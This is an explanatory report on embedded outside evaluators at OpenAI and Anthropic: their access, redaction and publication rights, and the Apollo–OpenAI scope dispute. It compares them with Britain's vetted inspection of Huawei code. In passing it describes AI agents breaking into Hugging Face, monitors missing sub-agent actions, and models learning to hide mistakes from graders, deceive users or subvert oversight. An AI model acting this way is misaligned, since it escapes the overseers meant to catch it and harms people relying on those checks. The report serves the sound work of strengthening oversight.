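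OpenAI published its own document on 22 September. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, set out four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. Constantin explains that the document relies on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants several assessors to take different parts of these cases, according to their expertise. They would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

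The two documents agree on using several evaluators and on letting them reach their own conclusions. They differ on other points.

| Subject | Evaluators' letter, 18 September | OpenAI's document, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who assess similar risks, with private conversations with staff | Assessment of safety cases from training to release, and grey-box access for testing safeguards |
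| Redactions before publication | Time-limited, and only to protect a few listed interests | The developer may request them |
| Time to fix problems | No delay apart from the redaction process | The developer gets time before publication |

OpenAI's plan conflicts only partly with the letter on access, because the plan covers training and internal use as well as released models. The conflict is clearest for safeguards, the filters and other protections around a model. OpenAI would let assessors see some of how these safeguards work and test whether they can be bypassed. An OpenAI employee assessing the same safeguards can presumably see all of how they work, and under the letter an evaluator could too.

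The letter's list of good reasons for redacting a publication includes intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, which is broad enough to cover most of what a developer would want to remove. The time limit is stricter, since a developer would eventually have to let the public see the evidence. Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer has a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator tells readers whether the redactions matter to her conclusions.

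The documents differ most on how they handle the time a developer needs to fix problems. Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that a monitor misses everything sub-agents do, and the developer needs until 1 May to repair it. Under the letter's terms, the evaluator could report in March that the monitoring had a serious gap and withhold the details until the repair. Under OpenAI's terms, the public would learn about the gap only after the company had fixed it.

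OpenAI has a reasonable argument for delay, because attackers can learn where to look from even a vague warning. Agents with internet access might read it too. But for those two months the company would be using agents that it could not properly monitor, and nobody outside could object. By the time the report came out, the problem would already be fixed. Security researchers usually handle this by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company hasn't fixed the fault. An evaluator could use the same rule and report both when she found each problem and when it was fixed.

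Some faults are too urgent to wait for either kind of report, and the letter addresses these through direct access to the board. Charnock and colleagues would also send serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about what to build, a danger that publication rights don't remove. It also mentions insufficient access and resources. Under its proposed design, as under OpenAI's, evaluators would try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. A developer that chose its own claims could make them modest enough to pass. Apollo Research's list of four claims makes this harder because it comes from outside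 the company and all four are demanding.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

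On 15 October Anthropic said that it had begun giving METR's team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices. Six people would be about a fifth of METR's 2025 staff. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

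| Evaluator | Status in October 2026 | Work or access announced |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Team in place | Employee-like access, with published risk assessments |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Working with Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards, alignment assessments |
| SecureBio | Working with Anthropic | Evaluation |
| Hugging Face | Early talks | None yet |

METR has the clearest right to publish. According to Boero, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This is a real change, because Anthropic could have blocked both of METR's earlier 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports. But readers may still not see the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's later assessment of research speed-up showed.

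Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In that assessment, the public received the conclusions but little of the best evidence. The open letter would allow only temporary redactions to protect critical intellectual property.

Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A fixed fee would satisfy the letter's ban on pay that depends on findings. But the letter also asks that evaluators be confident their funding will continue after a harsh report, and a fixed fee would not give Accenture that confidence. METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies.

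The letter's rule against other significant business may be harder for Accenture to satisfy. Accenture makes some of its money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it has customers who want good relations with the developers, and it may have a stake in how popular the developers' models are. A small non-profit has fewer such ties. But Accenture can hire at a scale that METR can't, and Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice.

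### Access, evidence and authority

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all of these promises. During the six days at OpenAI, for example, the investigators were in the building but could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues, so they had only part of the evidence they needed. They also had more material than they could analyze in that time and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

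Better access would have helped there, but evaluators also need methods that work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread doubts about the state of evaluation science and about evaluators' independence. An evaluator may read every log and still not know how to tell a harmless mistake from attempted sabotage. The developer can also redact evidence so that no one beyond the evaluator sees it.

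A useful test of each arrangement is whether it produces specific findings that could have gone against the developer. For example, it would be evidence if evaluators reported that they sent 500 harmful actions through a monitor and it missed 60. A developer could release those two numbers without revealing how to evade the monitor. A statement that six evaluators have employee-like access describes their access but not what they found.

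Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harsher criticism that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

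METR's May review of Anthropic's section on automated R&D was harsh, which partly answers the point about independence. Social ties may have subtler effects, such as on which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and admitting several organisations should reduce these. Six staff are a large commitment for METR but a small team to review a company where AI agents work around the clock.

The hardest part of the criticism to answer is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot make them leave because it dislikes their reports. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR is protected mainly by the embarrassment this would cause Anthropic after such a public promise.

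Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. By November Amodei was asking for a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. A law could make these evaluators much more like bank supervisors if it also took away the developer's power to choose and dismiss them.

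## OpenAI's pilot with evaluators working on site

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company.

The agreements offer less than Altman promised. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. An evaluator whose access depends on a question agreed in advance is less likely than an employee to come across a problem while looking for something else.

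### The four agreements

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as attempts by models to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo will examine the four claims it thinks every developer should be able to make, which cover training rewards, tests, internal use and whether someone would detect the reasoning behind subversion. In an earlier joint project, Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues.

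METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests more than its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

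Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably give the public less independent evidence than the other three will.

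| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in the largest reinforcement learning run? | Do OpenAI's alignment tests catch what they should? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
| Staff | Six | METR researchers | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
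| Duration | Four months | A first phase on one run | Six weeks from early December | Continuing collaboration |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals |
| Pay | Unclear | METR does not accept money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
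| Right to publish | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside testers, that some declined, and that payment never depended on results. Transluce declined compensation, which gives it one less reason to please OpenAI, but it still depends on the company for the machines it works on.

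### Company machines and a six-week limit

Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides. If the transcripts stay on those devices, a thief who steals an evaluator's own laptop won't get them, and nobody can copy a large dataset to a home computer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest limiting what evaluators can take off the premises.

Unless the agreement forbids it, OpenAI could see what evaluators search for and use that to prepare its answers, as the host of a virtual data room can. The evaluators also rely on OpenAI to preserve their work. The New York Times relied on OpenAI in the same way and lost its search results.

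Software matters too, because six weeks is a short time to read "a large number of transcripts". Suppose four people each read 100 transcripts a day for 30 working days, or 12,000 in all. If a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 transcripts, they have about a 30% chance of never seeing it. They could search far more transcripts with a program such as Docent, which Transluce makes for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce's agreement lets it use some of its own tools and tests on the models. A team that could use only OpenAI's tools might miss the same problems the company misses.

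Because access starts in early December, it will end in mid-January, after the holidays. An evaluator who notices a gap in her evidence while writing the report may be unable to go back and fill it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### Who may come in, and where they may work afterwards

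OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins. It can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. This could keep out someone with an undisclosed stake in a rival, or someone under pressure from a foreign intelligence service.

It could also keep out the person most likely to find a problem. A former OpenAI safety researcher, for example, would know which records to ask for, but the company could plausibly call her a confidentiality risk, especially if she had left on bad terms. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If OpenAI rejects any of Transluce's nominees, the report should state how many were rejected and the general reason.

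The pilot's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period temporarily bars evaluators from certain work, such as a job at a rival developer, to protect the confidential information they remember.

If the rule also covered assessments of rivals, METR would need different people for OpenAI than for Anthropic and could not easily compare the two companies. A narrower rule that covered only employment and paid consulting would avoid this, but an evaluator could still accidentally reveal confidential information to the next company they assess.

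Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't restrict anyone's work. For example, readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know about any acquisition talks, and disclosing them would not reveal technical secrets.

### Asking for more access

Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Requiring approval stops evaluators from collecting secrets unrelated to their question, but it also lets OpenAI end a line of inquiry just as it becomes interesting.

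Transluce might find that a deception test scores only a model's final answers, while the raw reasoning in the same transcripts shows the model planning to mislead the user. Transluce would then ask for logs of internal use to see whether this also happens in real work. If OpenAI refused, the public report could state that OpenAI had declined Transluce's request for the logs, and that Transluce therefore could not tell whether the flawed test had hidden a problem in practice.

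Transluce has said it will report every request in this way, including the ones OpenAI approves. This seems the most valuable of its terms, because a refusal can now damage OpenAI's reputation. Charnock and colleagues would go further and make approval the default, so that a developer could refuse only by giving the evaluator a specific reason.

However, evaluators can only request records they know about. Employees usually learn what exists by reading each other's messages, and none of the four organisations has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

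### Redaction and results on internal-only models

OpenAI's outside testers had weaker rights a year earlier. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain the limits on their work.

Under the new agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This clause can protect a training method that would be very valuable to a competitor. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could also use the clause to request the removal of most of the evidence. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

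Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule but hard to enforce, because a passage can be both embarrassing and dangerous to publish. A table of the attacks that a monitor misses would damage the company's reputation and also help an attacker. OpenAI could honestly cite the security risk as a reason to remove the table, and nobody could tell how much concern for its reputation had influenced the decision.

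Transluce also agreed to publish results only on released models, although it will have access to at least one internal-only model. This protects information about what OpenAI's next products can do, but it keeps the results that may matter most out of the public report. For example, a report on released models might have missed the danger from the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests overlook deception in 2% of the transcripts from released models and 15% of those from an internal one. The public would see only the 2% figure. Transluce could add that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but it could say the same if the internal model had done much better than the released ones.

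The restriction might be temporary. The 2025 excerpts count a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. If Transluce's agreement uses the same definition, Transluce could publish the 15% once OpenAI releases the model, but results for a model that OpenAI never releases would stay secret.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the example above, its members would see both figures and could ask the company's managers why the tests work so much worse on the internal model and whether staff should still be using it.

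The committee also hears disputes about access or redactions. Transluce first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to the company's executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce may also approach the committee directly. This gives an evaluator with an urgent worry an alternative to going to the press, which makes a leak less likely.

The risk is that a serious finding goes no further than the committee, which could read about the 15%, accept management's assurances and say nothing in public. Transluce mentions no step beyond the committee. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding a route to a government body for serious, unresolved concerns as these assessments mature.

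### Staff attestation

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming what the employee said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

For example, an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that one monitor was off for two weeks in October.

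1. The evaluator looks for independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If she finds it, she can use it without an attestation, although OpenAI may still request redactions.
2. If she can't find any, she asks OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off.
3. OpenAI checks. If the engineer was right, it can confirm this, and the report can include it.
4. If OpenAI refuses, the report can mention a refused attestation but not the engineer's claim.

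Attestation has advantages over talking to engineers, who misremember things, speak loosely and sometimes reveal secrets unrelated to the question. A formal request also makes the company investigate, as METR's questions about chain-of-thought training did at Anthropic. The company is more accountable for a signed statement than for an engineer's remark.

But the rule most limits the reporting of facts that no document records, which is where employees can help an evaluator most. An evaluator who heard from an employee about an incident like the one with Anthropic's unlogged agents might be unable to confirm it independently, and the company could keep it out of her report by declining to attest to it.

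A request for attestation can also expose the person who talked. If only three engineers knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI would have a short list of suspects. The evaluator could reduce this danger by sending her requests in batches, mixed with questions she thought of herself. She should also publish how many attestations she requested and how many OpenAI refused, since two refusals out of 40 would suggest something very different from 20.

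NPR reports that OpenAI also approves in advance certain employees to talk to Apollo's evaluators, and that the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The rule prevents evaluators from picking up secrets from unrelated projects, but it also prevents employees who aren't on the approved list from reporting problems to them in confidence. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

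### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees had a recent reason to be careful, because The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information. They said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and had played no part in a leak to The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

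Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak believed they allowed close communication with the evaluators. The letter says that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

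Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found "a pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, and called it a significant breach of trust. An internal memo denied that the company had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. Bot Mutiny found no sign that any outside review had tested either account.

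OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company can't let each employee decide alone which secrets to share, and the public has not seen the evidence. But other employees know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, at least partly over contact with outsiders, and that the company hasn't publicly explained what contact it allows. A cautious engineer might therefore answer an evaluator's question as narrowly as possible, or ask not to be on the approved list. The three researchers said former colleagues had already become afraid to speak and work as they used to.

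The pilot may make an employee on the list safer, because OpenAI would find it hard to punish her for discussing an agreed subject with an evaluator it had told her she could talk to. An employee who isn't on the list is worse off, because she has to tell OpenAI that she wants to talk before she can say anything of substance.

OpenAI could reduce the fear by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for honestly answering an evaluator's question within the agreed scope. The evaluators could also choose some interviewees at random from a full staff list, so that an interview would not mark anyone as a complainer. Until then, they should not be reassured if the staff they meet report no problems.

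### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

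Meinke's and Chen's descriptions may differ partly because Meinke was describing the whole assessment, while Chen was describing the "initial" access that OpenAI meant to give. OpenAI's November announcement does not settle the matter. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models, checkpoints and monitoring systems. The plurals suggest more than one part of one model's training, but "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI.

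A narrow scope can suit a narrow question. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and its question is about that run. Apollo's four claims are much broader, and even the one about training would be hard to support with evidence from only one part of training. Suppose a model learns early in training that it scores better when it hides its mistakes from the grader, and Apollo sees only a later stage that doesn't reward this. Apollo could correctly report that it found no such reward, although the model had already learned the habit. Another of the claims is about what models did during internal use, which training records can't establish.

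In a memo, Nightingale similarly judged the access insufficient for assessing Apollo's claims and less than OpenAI had promised in November. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the company's record in general terms, telling Axios that it had "walked the walk" on safety.

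The dispute is public because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. In METR's pilot with four developers, by contrast, a company could leave without public disclosure. Chen's complaint suggests that OpenAI did not expect Apollo to use this right during a negotiation. But if Apollo had waited until its first report to do so, OpenAI would have had less reason to widen access in time to affect the results.

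The talks were continuing on 5 December. If OpenAI does not widen the scope, Apollo could report only whether it found rewards for subversion in the part of training it saw, and list the other three claims as untested.

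## Security-cleared reviewers of Huawei's code and of AI models

OpenAI itself screens the outside evaluators in its pilot, but it lacks a government's access to police and intelligence files. Governments already vet people before showing them state secrets, and they could vet AI evaluators too. Britain has done something similar since 2010, when security-cleared staff began inspecting the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

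### How a clearance works

Nobody can apply for a security clearance alone. In the United States, a federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor the application, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026). In Britain, the government vets people because of their role, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. An independent AI researcher therefore needs a government body or a suitable employer to sponsor her before vetting can begin.

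She then fills in a long questionnaire about her past, her money and her foreign contacts. Investigators check her answers, and an official decides whether to clear her, a stage called adjudication. The main American levels are Secret and Top Secret. The three most common British levels are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material (National Audit Office, *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, 2023).

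Someone with a clearance may read classified material only if she needs it for her work, a rule called "need to know", and she usually has to read it in premises the government has approved. Americans with access to the most closely held intelligence also agree to submit related writing for government review before they publish it, even after they leave the job.

Official American figures on waiting times for security clearances depend on which people and stages they include. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that the government's quarterly reports combine contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits. An outside AI evaluator would probably be in a contractor's position.

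| What the figure measures | Top Secret | Secret | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, investigation stage, average | 97 days | 59 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, adjudication stage, average | 126 days | 117 days | ClearanceJobs |
| All applicants, investigation stage only, fastest 90% of cases, April to June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council |

Getting a Top Secret clearance takes contractors an average of 243 days, so an evaluator who applied in January could expect an answer around September. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of contractor cases averaged 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government's targets are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret.

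The shorter times in the table's last row come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Top Secret investigations used to take 157 days on that measure, so investigators have become much faster, but contractors now wait longer for adjudication than for investigation. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. All these figures warrant some caution, because *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that in December 2025 congressional auditors found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

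Britain publishes less about how long vetting takes. The National Audit Office found that 72% of Security Checks took longer than 25 days in 2022–23, and that the backlog of Developed Vetting cases peaked at 14,600 in June 2022. The vetting service later announced in Civil Service World's *Vetting better* that its times were back within agreed levels. When asked in April 2026 for the longest recent wait, the minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Defence* that the service was meeting its targets but that releasing detailed figures could harm national security.

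### The inspection centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei became prominent in Britain after it won part of a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004. To manage the security risk, the company and the government agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre. But the staff's first obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as the HCSEC Oversight Board explained in its *1st Annual Report* (2015).

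The government created the oversight board in 2014. Its chair was a senior GCHQ official who went on to lead the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's cyber defence arm. His deputy was a Huawei executive, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the phone companies. The board worked by consensus, but if its members disagreed, the chair could decide.

Staff had to be British nationals who could pass Developed Vetting, which intelligence officers also need. This made hiring difficult. The centre had 25 staff and four vacancies in 2014, and some recruits resigned when they received the vetting questionnaire. It employed 38 people at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Three people it had already hired failed vetting in 2017, and another failed in 2018.

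Vetting typically took six months. Until it was complete, new staff worked under escort and did not contribute directly to evaluation reports. The board blamed early delays on the government's backlog, not Huawei. During the pandemic, one employee was still waiting after 12 months.

The board's reports give the cost only in relative terms. The 2018 budget was 160% of the previous year's, partly because the centre moved to a larger building. If each of 39 employees cost £120,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, staff alone would have cost about £4.7 million. That would be a small sum for a company of Huawei's size, but it would have covered the inspection of only one company's products in one country.

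Huawei sent its source code to Banbury, where inspectors examined individual products and whole networks as a particular phone company would build them. There was far too much code to read by hand, so they wrote tools to scan it. In 2019 they completed 42 product evaluations and met the NCSC's goal of examining every relevant product at least once every two years.

When the inspectors found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases they could withhold the full details from Huawei until the British networks had protected themselves, and they did this in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. OpenAI, by contrast, sees the findings first under its terms for outside evaluators.

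Since Huawei paid the inspectors, the board hired cleared auditors from Ernst & Young each year to check their independence, at the government's expense. The auditors never reported a major concern, but they did find some ways in which Huawei could have influenced the work:

- Huawei's British managers had set the inspectors' annual bonuses without the centre's own managers reviewing them.
- Three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei in 2019 before the NCSC or the phone companies had them.
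- Huawei delivered six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020 later than agreed.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* adds that an unspecified "contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect. Nobody showed that any of these problems changed a finding. It is still worth asking about them, particularly about who sets the bonuses, whenever a developer pays an evaluator.

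### Was it the code in use?

Phone networks run binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Even a perfect inspection of the source code would prove little if the network ran a binary built from different code. The inspectors therefore tried to rebuild products from the source code in Banbury and compare the results with the binaries Huawei supplied to its customers. They called a sufficiently close match "binary equivalence".

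They first tried this in 2011 and failed, partly because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of it, and finished in 2017, three months early. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than the old one.

Even with the full code, inspectors struggled to match it to Huawei's finished products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes how Huawei's engineers built those products on machines cluttered with files from earlier builds, and how some of their tools could produce different output from the same input. After great effort on both sides, the inspectors matched one product, but no British phone company could install that version because it was incompatible with the other software on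 their networks.

By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight builds, so the NCSC was confident that they had inspected those specific products. But each match was a special project, and Huawei's ordinary process still didn't produce one. So for most of the centre's first decade, its fully vetted inspectors had Huawei's source code in their own building but could not show that it was the code running in most of Britain's Huawei equipment.

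Reviewers of AI models have a similar problem, since a developer could let them test one version of a model and then release another, perhaps because of a late change to its training. Part of this is easier to check than it was for Huawei, because a reviewer can compare a digital fingerprint of the model weights she tested with one of the weights on the company's servers. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the filters, the standing instructions or the settings for particular accounts. The fingerprints would still have matched during the months when Anthropic's filters were off for its data vendors.

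### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment. That year the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, many of them basic mistakes. The NCSC concluded that Huawei's engineering had serious and systematic defects, but did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

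Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid certain unsafe functions, but the inspectors found code that gave unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so a simple search for the forbidden names would have missed them. The NCSC thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. An AI developer's staff could satisfy a reviewer's checklist in the same way, for example by renaming a risky process so that a rule no longer applies to it.

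In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network. Huawei repaired them on time, but its engineers also added a command that could switch off a layer of protective checks. The inspectors caught this because they examined the repair as well as the original fault. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed the individual vulnerabilities the inspectors reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

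The board's published reports from 2015 and from 2018 to 2021 had no confidential annex and, according to the board, contained its full analysis. Every board member, including the Huawei executives, agreed to them. The need for agreement may have softened some sentences, but it made the criticisms harder for Huawei to dismiss.

However, the government decided whether to publish the reports. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that none had appeared since 2021, and cites the Telegraph's claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve them. The inspectors were still working in Banbury. Britain had ordered Huawei's removal from its 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC judged that new American sanctions would make some products too hard to assess.

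### Government testers of AI models

Governments began testing frontier AI models themselves in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 in several security-relevant areas, according to Hurel and colleagues. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the Claude report, the testers said they could routinely get around the model's safeguards, which shows that government reviewers can publish findings unfavorable to a developer.

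The American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models under voluntary agreements, some of which date from 2026, so it depends on developers' goodwill, as METR does. The government refocused it on national security in 2025, and its tasks now include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. This focus may give CAISI better access to intelligence about threats, but it also gives the centre more reasons to withhold what it finds.

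Clearances are hardest to avoid in tests of whether AI models can help someone build nuclear weapons. American law treats much information about the design of these weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. An uncleared tester who asks a model how to build a warhead cannot tell whether the answer is correct, and a correct answer may leave classified information on her laptop.

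Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons. The agency's experts assessed what Claude models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. They also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its uncleared staff could read, and the company used it to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter had been right 96% of the time in early tests.

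The list of warning signs is a useful model for other dangerous subjects because it let the cleared experts keep the secrets and pass on only what the engineers needed. Outsiders still have to trust NNSA about the danger, since they learned how well the filter worked but not how much dangerous information Claude could produce.

| Reviewers | What they saw | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
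| HCSEC | Huawei's source code and equipment | The number and type of flaws, and the board's level of confidence, until 2021 |
| AISI | 30 models in 2023–25, some before release | Some test results, including weak safeguards |
| CAISI | Models that developers agreed to provide | Some test results, including the joint reports with AISI |
| NNSA | Claude's abilities on nuclear subjects | The accuracy of a filter, but not the model's abilities |

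All four worked for a government or under its direction, unlike METR or Apollo Research. If independent evaluators had clearances, they might get this kind of access and have more freedom to choose their questions.

### The case for clearing independent experts

Vetting can reveal things a developer would struggle to discover, such as hidden debts or ties to a foreign intelligence service. Four of HCSEC's recruits passed an initial screening and began work before vetting ruled them out. A frontier developer has reason to fear the same kind of applicant, because a foreign government seeking its secrets might find it easier to infiltrate a small evaluation organisation than the developer itself.

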